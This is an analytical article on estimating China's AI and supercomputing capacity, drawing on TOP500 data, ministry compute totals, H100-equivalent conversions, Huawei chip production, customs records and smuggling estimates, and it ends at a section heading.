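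The figure of 20,480 nodes probably comes from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), an April paper that calls that many nodes "the full machine". That is exactly 80 cabinets at 256 nodes each. Lockwood inferred a larger machine, of 92 cabinets and 23,552 nodes, from a network diagram that the machine's designer, Lu Yutong, showed in June. The centre may still have been installing cabinets in the spring, and the Linpack run then used most of the finished machine. Or the April team may have had only 80 cabinets to work with. The three node counts give peaks of 2.47, 2.74 and 2.84 exaflop/s, a spread of 15 percent even though the machine's owners wanted its speed to be known.

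The same arithmetic can catch errors in good sources. Dongarra's appendix lists 13,698,720 cores for LineShine, which is 22,680 nodes × 604 cores per node. Somebody probably entered 604 instead of 608.

Before April 2026, outsiders had much less information. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes a 256-node pilot system in which the two LX2 processors of a node "collectively" had over 256 cores. *Matrix-PIC* (2026) gives over 256 cores for each processor, running at 1.3 GHz or more. Because both papers give only a minimum core count, any speed calculated from it is also a minimum. The *Matrix-PIC* figures give 42.6 teraflop/s per processor, which is 29 percent too low, and using the flame paper's core count would halve that result.

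Misjudging the operations per cycle can cause a larger error. An LX2 core also has a vector unit, which *Matrix-PIC* puts at about a quarter of the matrix unit's 64-bit speed. An analyst who knew only about the vector units would have estimated LineShine's peak at less than 0.7 exaflop/s.

### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are missing from the TOP500, but both appeared in papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. Researchers who want credit for running a program on a whole supercomputer have to give some idea of how big the machine is.

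The flame paper reports that OceanLight has 102,400 nodes, each with one processor that peaks at 13.824 teraflop/s. The formula therefore gives a peak of 1.42 exaflop/s for the machine. Kahaner's estimate of its measured speed, 1.05 exaflop/s, is 74 percent of that peak. TaihuLight, OceanLight's predecessor, also reached 74 percent of its peak on Linpack, so the two figures for OceanLight support each other.

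Tianhe-3's speed is harder to estimate because the public figures are totals, with no component figures to check them against. Kahaner gives 1.3 exaflop/s as its sustained speed, but an anonymous account from 2021 gave 1.3 as its peak. If the machine's measured speed is between 64 and 80 percent of its peak (the figures for El Capitan and LineShine), a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s would mean a measured speed of 0.83 to 1.04, and a measured speed of 1.3 would mean a peak of 1.6 to 2.0.

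Efficiency varies widely between machines. The Chinese Society of Computer Science's 2024 ranking gives each machine's measured and peak speeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. The fastest reached 79 percent of its peak, but the next two, which combine ordinary processors with accelerators, reached 53 and 52 percent. An analyst who knows only a hidden machine's peak should allow for efficiencies from 52 to 79 percent unless there is evidence of its design.

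Sometimes a core count provides that evidence. The fastest machine in the Chinese ranking is unnamed, but it has 15,974,400 cores, the same number as exactly 40,960 of OceanLight's 390-core processors. TaihuLight also has 40,960 processors. The unnamed machine's listed peak of 620 petaflop/s is about 10 percent higher per processor than OceanLight's, but it may well be a smaller system related to OceanLight, with a faster clock.

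According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra described a longer list of hidden Chinese systems, with at least three of 1.3 to 1.7 exaflop/s and one of 2 exaflop/s that uses Hygon processors. Together they would total 5.9 to 7.1 exaflop/s. Nobody has confirmed these figures, and it is unclear whether they are peak or measured performance.

The April paper that listed LineShine with 20,480 nodes also used another exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, with 5,632 nodes. None of the five exascale systems on the TOP500 has that name. Each node would need to peak at 178 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic for the machine to reach one exaflop/s, which is plausible because Dongarra lists 251 teraflop/s for an El Capitan node. The machine could be one that Dongarra had already heard about under a different name, so adding it to his total might count it twice.

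### Why first place says little about AI

LineShine ranked first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP, which allows lower-precision arithmetic, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |

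The processor's design explains most of the difference. An LX2 is only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so LineShine could hardly have gained much more from lower precision. An Nvidia H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, because Nvidia devoted most of the chip's arithmetic circuits to low-precision numbers. HPL therefore overstates the AI performance of a machine like LineShine and understates that of one built from AI chips.

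LineShine is at the top of the TOP500, but it has less than a quarter of the AI computing speed of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, whether measured at 16 or 8 bits. Its 16-bit peak is 10.9 exaflop/s and an H100's is 989 teraflop/s, so it equals about 11,000 H100s. At 8 bits, the measure used for H100-equivalents, it equals about 22,000, because an LX2 is four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while an H100 is only twice as fast. However, the LX2's 8-bit operations are on integers, which suit running a model better than training one.

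### The ministry's 1,882 exaflop/s

China publishes a national figure for AI compute, which it calls "intelligent computing power". In April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, announced that it had reached 1,882 exaflop/s by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with the TOP500 and reported that some experts saw a possible "dark pool" of compute. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that all of China's listed machines together came to about 0.31 exaflop/s.

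The ministry's total covers AI computing across the country, not just the machines on a voluntary list, and it includes what The Star describes as simpler calculations. The newspaper says the two figures are not directly comparable and puts the ministry's total at "roughly 120 to 230 exaflops" by the TOP500's standard. It does not explain the conversion, but the range corresponds to dividing the ministry's total by about 16 and 8. Numerical precision would then account for a factor of 8 to 16 in the 6,000-fold difference. The remaining factor of roughly 400 to 750 comes mostly from coverage, with some inflation if the ministry adds up peak speeds.

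LineShine's debut showed how much the ratio depends on coverage. It raised China's listed total from about 0.3 to at most 2.5 exaflop/s, so the ratio fell from 6,000 to less than 1,000 even though the ministry's figure had grown. All 500 machines in the November 2026 edition totaled 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews, which is still less than a sixth of the lower converted figure for China.

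The conversion to 64 bits is also unreliable, and an analyst interested in AI doesn't need it. Dividing by 16 is right for Nvidia's A100, which peaks at 312 teraflop/s at 16 bits and 19.5 at 64. But the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China under American export rules, peaks at 148 at 16 bits and only 1 at 64. If every chip in China were an H20, the national total would be 13 exaflop/s at 64 bits, and if every chip were an LX2, it would be 470. The true total lies somewhere between, and the range of 120 to 230 looks far too narrow unless the mix of chips is known.

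### Finding the counting rule

Converting the total into a number of AI chips requires knowing the precision, which Zhang did not give but the ministry's next update did. Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 exaflop/s at the end of June 2026, labelled FP16 (16-bit), and growth of 177 percent in a year. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflop/s, and 177 percent growth from there gives 2,183, close to the reported total. The ministry therefore almost certainly counted the same way throughout, so the 1,882 should be a 16-bit figure too.

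Older official figures followed a different rule. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry total of 280 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, of which only 90 exaflop/s was AI compute. Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute at 725.3 exaflop/s for the same year.

| Date | AI compute, exaflop/s | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
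| 2024 | 725 | IDC and Inspur |
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |

The ministry's figures for China's AI compute rose almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, much more likely because of a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit counting than because of real growth. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, converted AI compute to 32 bits in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), and the Beijing Municipal Government's definition of data centre compute also used 32 bits.

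The industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (MIIT, 2023) does not give a precision in its definition of computing power, but it equates one exaflop/s with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Five of those would peak at about half an exaflop/s at 64 bits, which suggests that the ministry was counting at 32 bits. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and an LX2 is about twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32. It is therefore plausible that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit counting would raise the total for a mixed stock of chips about eightfold.

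Official bodies also give different totals. The National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaflop/s at 16 bits for the end of 2025 (Gao, 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). In August 2026 Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure of 2.4 million for the end of June, up 50.9 percent since December (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That increase is consistent with the Data Administration's figure, so the two figures probably belong to the same series. The June figure is 10 percent higher than the ministry's for the same date, a difference of 215 exaflop/s, or the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s.

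### From exaflop/s to chips

Dividing 1,882 exaflop/s by 989 teraflop/s per H100 gives about 1.9 million H100s, and the June figure of 2,185 exaflop/s gives about 2.2 million. Both estimates depend on several assumptions.

There is good evidence that the total is for 16-bit precision. The conversion also assumes that the total is dense, meaning that it counts every operation in a matrix multiplication. Nvidia advertises a second speed for the H100, 1,979 teraflop/s, which applies when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip. If the ministry added up speeds of this second kind, the estimate would fall from 1.9 million to 950,000. It is unclear from the ministry's announcements which kind it used, and this is the largest single uncertainty in the conversion.

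A national total is also accurate only if the chips it includes exist and work. CAICT's 2021 white paper estimated the computing power of the world's AI chips from shipments, not from a count of chips in data centres. It multiplied each year's shipments by the average speed of that year's chips and added up six years, assuming servers last that long. The ministry has not said whether it still estimates China's total this way. If it does, the figure includes chips that are broken or not yet installed and omits any missing from the shipment data.

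The 1.9 million figure measures total computing speed in H100 equivalents, not the number of chips. If the average chip in China were 40 percent as fast as an H100, the same total would mean about 4.8 million chips. An inspector would have to find all of them, while an analyst comparing training capacity might need only the total speed.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. A LineShine node has 64 GB of fast memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 140 GB, so it must be split across at least three nodes or partly stored in slower memory. According to measurements Lockwood collected, the slower memory runs at about a fourteenth of the fast memory's speed. LineShine also ranked first on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data, but it reached 22 petaflop/s, less than 1 percent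 of its peak.

Networks slow large machines further. When thousands of processors train a model together, they have to keep exchanging results, and those with slow connections wait. In OceanLight, each group of 256 nodes shares 48 links to the rest of the machine. Lockwood estimates that LineShine's nodes could together send almost eight times as much data as the top level of its network can carry. He inferred this from a diagram, but a cheap network would be consistent with the designers' efforts to save money on optical parts.

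Software can matter as much as hardware. Dongarra reports that a new method for running attention, a central operation in today's language models, was on average 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier method, with no change in the processors' peak speed. A country that buys unfamiliar chips may therefore need years of programming to get the performance its hardware totals suggest, and those totals would not reflect the improvement.

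National totals also don't show how the chips are grouped. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each by the end of June. If each had exactly 10,000 cards as fast as an H100, they would provide 514 exaflop/s, less than a quarter of the ministry's total. Either some of these facilities are much bigger, or most of the compute is in smaller centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) estimates that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end cards, while centres with at most a tenth of that speed can train small models or run finished ones.

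Many chips may also sit idle. The ministry reports that 71.4 percent of racks are in use, but a rack can be in use while its chips do nothing. The Beijing government, for example, defines rack utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total. CAICT's 2025 report found that workloads vary widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned investors as needing improvement. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) attributes the problem to incompatible hardware in different regions, network bottlenecks and a mismatch between supply and demand.

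An analyst estimating how much AI work China does should discount peak speed heavily, though nobody outside China has the data to say by how much. But peak speed is the safer measure for checking a limit on chips, because the owner of an idle chip can put it to work at any time.

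## Counting the chips a country makes and buys openly

An analyst who doesn't want to depend on a ministry's announcements can add up the chips that have entered a country's stock:

stock = legal imports + domestic production − chips retired or exported

The sum of the chips a country makes and buys openly includes chips in buildings that nobody has found, which a tally of known data centres misses. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted the verified Chinese systems and warned readers to treat the figures as lower bounds. The sum excludes chips that the country's companies rent abroad, because those are not in the country. It also excludes smuggled chips, which need a separate estimate because the evidence for them is of a different kind.

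In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated legal chip imports at about 460,000 H100e (90 percent range 395,000 to 570,000) and domestic production at 904,000 H100e (560,000 to 1.1 million).

| Chips | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
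| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Five smaller Chinese designers | 195,000 | 37,000 |

The two subtotals add up to about 1.37 million H100e. If their errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 million. The table covers 4.4 million chips, about three for every H100e.

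### From a vendor's accounts to H100e

Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and have to publish their revenue, but they rarely say how many chips of each model they sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates those numbers. Epoch AI divides a company's AI chip revenue among its chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

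AMD, for example, said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. The main model that year, the MI300X, sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from the MI300X, AMD would have shipped between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. Both the prices and the split of revenue between models are uncertain, so You and colleagues draw random values for them many times and report the median result with a range.

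A worldwide total still has to be divided by country. For the A100, on sale from 2020, ChinaTalk had to estimate what fraction went to China, and that estimate accounts for most of the range for legal imports. Later chips were easier to count because American export controls led Nvidia to make versions for the Chinese market, and nearly every sale of those belongs in China's total. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the United States extended the rules to those chips, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20, which it sold until April 2025.

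The H20 line shows the conversion. An H20 peaks at 296 teraflop/s at 8 bits and an H100 at 1,979, so one H20 counts as 296 ÷ 1,979, or 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 units therefore comes to about 224,000 H100e. (All seven digits come from a model. Nobody counted the chips that exactly.)

The rating understates the H20's value for running finished models. Nvidia gave the chip unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for this work. An analyst worried about how many copies of a model China can run should count the 1.5 million H20s as far more than 224,000 H100e.

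The AMD count is less certain. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of the MI308X, AMD's version for China, but You and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in large numbers. Removing these chips would lower the estimate of legal imports by less than 5 percent.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Several of its smaller rivals are listed or preparing to list, so they publish sales figures or will have to, but Huawei is unlisted and does not disclose how many Ascend chips it makes. The main estimates for 2025 come from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. You et al. compared these estimates before choosing their own.

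| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | at least 230,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both | | 70,000–150,000 |

You et al. published their own H100e figure. The other figures use ChinaTalk's ratings of about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C. Bernstein's count is 13 percent below SemiAnalysis's but implies 30 percent less compute, because Bernstein thought Huawei was slower to switch to the more powerful 910C.

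The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is a quarter of the one that You and colleagues chose. They suggest that American officials may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That is plausible, since Huawei had been using foreign processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and foreign memory. The lower figure is more useful for estimating what China could make if imports stopped, but the higher one is right for the stock of existing chips, which includes those with foreign parts.

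You et al. sided with SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed and it knew the industry better. Those are fair reasons, but they don't independently confirm the estimate. ChinaTalk's Huawei total doesn't either, because it comes from Epoch AI's data.

The speed of each chip is uncertain too. Published figures for the 910B at 16 bits run from 280 to 400 teraflop/s, depending on the variant. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so You et al. assume that the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the 910B is. If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, ChinaTalk's domestic total would fall by about 250,000 H100e.

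Even a correct specification gives only a chip's peak performance. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's hardware has not appeared on ClusterMAX, an independent rating of AI computing clusters. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. The failure is stronger evidence of immature software than of problems with the chips themselves.

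### Working back from the parts

An analyst can also estimate output from what goes into a chip. An Ascend 910C needs two logic dies, which do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keep them supplied with data. Each input sets a ceiling:

chips ≤ the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Only the scarcer input needs an accurate count. Packaging, which joins the parts, can lower the result further if some assemblies fail.

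The calculation for logic dies starts with the number of silicon wafers a foundry processes and the yield, which is the fraction of dies on each wafer that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die.

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's dies, which measure 665 mm² each. If D is 0.2, about 26 percent of them would work, enough for 10 chips. Huawei's 2026 model, the Ascend 950, also uses two dies, but they are only about 400 mm² each. A wafer holds about 143 of those, and 45 percent would work, enough for 32 chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei probably shrank the die for this reason, since it now relies more on the Chinese foundry SMIC. If D were 0.1, a wafer would produce 20 of the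 910C chips instead of 10. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so an outsider who knew its exact wafer count could still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two.

A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. American rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020, so Huawei obtained the dies through intermediaries, and TSMC's accounts would show the sales under other customers' names. An estimate based on SMIC's output alone would miss every Ascend built with TSMC dies. An analyst who counted the dies as imports and the finished chips as domestic production would count them twice.

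An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is exempt from export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Why memory sets the limit

HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic. Few companies can mass-produce it, and China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

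Its estimate of Huawei's production for 2026, 1.5 million chips, therefore follows the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A 950 performs about 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or half an H100e. If each 910C counts as 0.77 H100e, the chips in the table total about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's published 880,000. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million much faster chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent if we take the top of Huawei's error range and the bottom of Nvidia's.

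The estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is less certain than the comparison with Nvidia. Half of those chips are 950PRs, and that figure comes from press reports of Huawei's plans, with a check that CXMT could have supplied the memory. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the estimate unless the reports all draw on the same plan. But even if Huawei made twice as many chips, it would produce less than 8 percent of Nvidia's compute.

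For later years, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, much of each year's increase appears in the next year's output. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent, since rival Chinese designers want the memory too. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

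Memory will gradually become a poorer guide to Huawei's compute. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a combined gap of almost 200 times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in 2028 to be 11 times in memory and 9 times in computing per gigabyte, which would still be a gap of about 100 times. Nearly half of that gap (on a logarithmic scale) would come from the chips' design, so an analyst would need good specifications as much as a good count of memory.

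Analysts have better data for the American designers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset of the logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. If the chip sales estimates implied more memory than the industry had made, they would be wrong. The dataset doesn't cover any Chinese designers.

### Customs records

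Foreign chips have to cross a border, where customs offices record them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on those records, that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The method depends on almost the whole foreign supply starting from one place, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China had 18 percent of the chips but about 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

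ChinaTalk's 1.37 million H100e is about 7 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had estimated for the leading chip designers by then. Customs data can also pick up smuggled chips, which would account for much of the difference between 7 and 10 percent. The two results are compatible but share a weakness. Customs data don't cover chips made and used in China, so the 10 percent includes a separate estimate of domestic production, which is subject to the same doubts about Huawei's output.

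Customs records need interpretation. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that Chinese customs recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships to. If a server built in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Some of that trade is smuggling, but the gap alone doesn't prove it.

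Customs codes have no category for AI chips. According to the website World Trade Atlas, the codes it uses cannot separate them from ordinary processors and computers. Nanos and colleagues use prices to identify AI servers instead. In the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia, the average value was between $350,000 and $450,000 per server, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much.

Prices work well at that level but less well when the average is lower. Suppose that AI servers cost $400,000 and ordinary ones $10,000. An average of $100,000 would then mean that 23 percent of the servers, with 92 percent of the value, were for AI. If AI servers cost $200,000 instead, the same average would mean that 47 percent were for AI, about twice as many. Prices do change that much. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight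 of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8 bits and has more memory. The United States banned its sale to China until December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. According to the think tank IFP, exporters must certify that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers. By May 2026, the US government had approved ten buyers.

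Beijing then held the chips back because it wants companies to use Chinese processors where they can. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. The American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland in all.

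The size of China's legal imports since April 2026 therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst counts Hong Kong as part of China. American export rules do, and on that definition the chips in storage add 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. Counting only the mainland adds 40,000 H100e. An estimate of the computing power Chinese companies can use today should exclude the stored chips, but a verifier checking a national limit should probably count them like any other idle chips.

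Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. If Nvidia delivered the whole order, every 0.1 H100e in the card's rating would add 300,000 H100e to the national total. The cards would count under an agreement only if its counting rule covered graphics cards.

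### Dead chips and the growing domestic share

ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have failed. The error is probably modest so far, because most of the stock is two or three years old. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a chip sold in mid-2024 has an 88 percent chance of still working at the end of 2026. At 15 percent a year, the chance is 67 percent. There are no public figures for the failure rate in Chinese data centres, and Huawei's chips may not fail at the same rate as Nvidia's. Under an agreement, an owner could also easily cheat by reporting working chips as scrapped.

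A larger problem is that the best evidence covers a shrinking share of the supply. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e for 2026 is 22 times the compute of the H200s that have reached the mainland. American company accounts and customs records can help check the H200 count, but they contain almost nothing about Huawei's finished Ascend chips.

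For two years, the foreign parts in Huawei's Ascend chips gave outsiders some indirect evidence of how many were made, because Samsung and TSMC know roughly how many parts they made and sold. That evidence disappears too as the stockpile of foreign parts runs out and CXMT and SMIC take over the supply. Export controls have slowed China's production, but they have also moved it to domestic factories, where only China can count the output.

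## Estimating smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's count of 1.37 million H100e covers only the chips that companies made or sold openly. Chinese buyers have also obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls, and Chinese companies rent many more in other countries. Nobody reports the smuggled or the rented chips, although cloud companies could report the rented ones.

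The US government does not have good records of smuggling either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS. Chip companies have little reason to find out where their products end up, because an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. With so few people looking, the small number of documented cases is weak evidence that smuggling is rare.

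### Working up from the alleged cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips that left the legal supply chain (diversion) and once from chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

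The diversion estimate starts from 12 allegations in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed. That rule excludes, for example, an alleged $170 million order for 750 servers, which fell through because of one company's compliance controls (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

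Two allegations account for about 90 percent of the total. The larger one concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the three sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia and that most went on to China. The indictment does not name Supermicro. Gerut reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that an internal investigation is under way. Supermicro responded to earlier reports linking its servers to smuggling by saying that it followed all American export requirements.

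Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, by assuming that half were Nvidia's B200, a newer chip worth about 2.5 H100e. If all the chips had been H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by two of the smaller cases, the total would be only 100,000 H100e. The indictment also gives a specific value for only part of the servers that reached China, $510 million in April and May 2025.

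The second large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e. But chips absent from an inventory may be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody visited. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This finding justifies further investigation but doesn't show where the chips are.

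Epoch AI therefore discounts the list. Its model varies the Supermicro figure from half to all of the $2.5 billion and the Megaspeed figure from zero to 50,000 chips, then cuts everything by about 20 percent to allow for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of those ranges, the 282,000 H100e falls to about 150,000.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Some smuggling never comes to light, so Epoch AI divides the discounted total by the fraction that it thinks does:

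smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is real ÷ detection rate

Its median detection rate is 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60).

| Detection rate | From all 282,000 H100e alleged | From the discounted 150,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, as in the last column, gives nearly the same range, so the other uncertainties add little to the spread.

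Epoch AI based its 25 percent detection rate on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and no evidence about chips supports it. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also argues that detection is easier than interception, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments. These are sensible reasons to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but they don't establish whether it is 25 or 50 percent. A rate of 50 percent would halve the estimate of smuggled chips.

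Using a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be discovered. A rate of 25 percent implies that about 450,000 H100e escaped notice, which is equivalent to three more schemes as large as the whole Supermicro allegation, or about 160 the average size of the ten smaller cases. A billion-dollar scheme involves more people and paperwork than a small one, so it is probably easier to discover. If so, 25 percent is too low for most of the compute on the list, and the estimate is too high. But BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public, so investigators may already know about other large cases that are not yet public.

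### Working back from sellers in China

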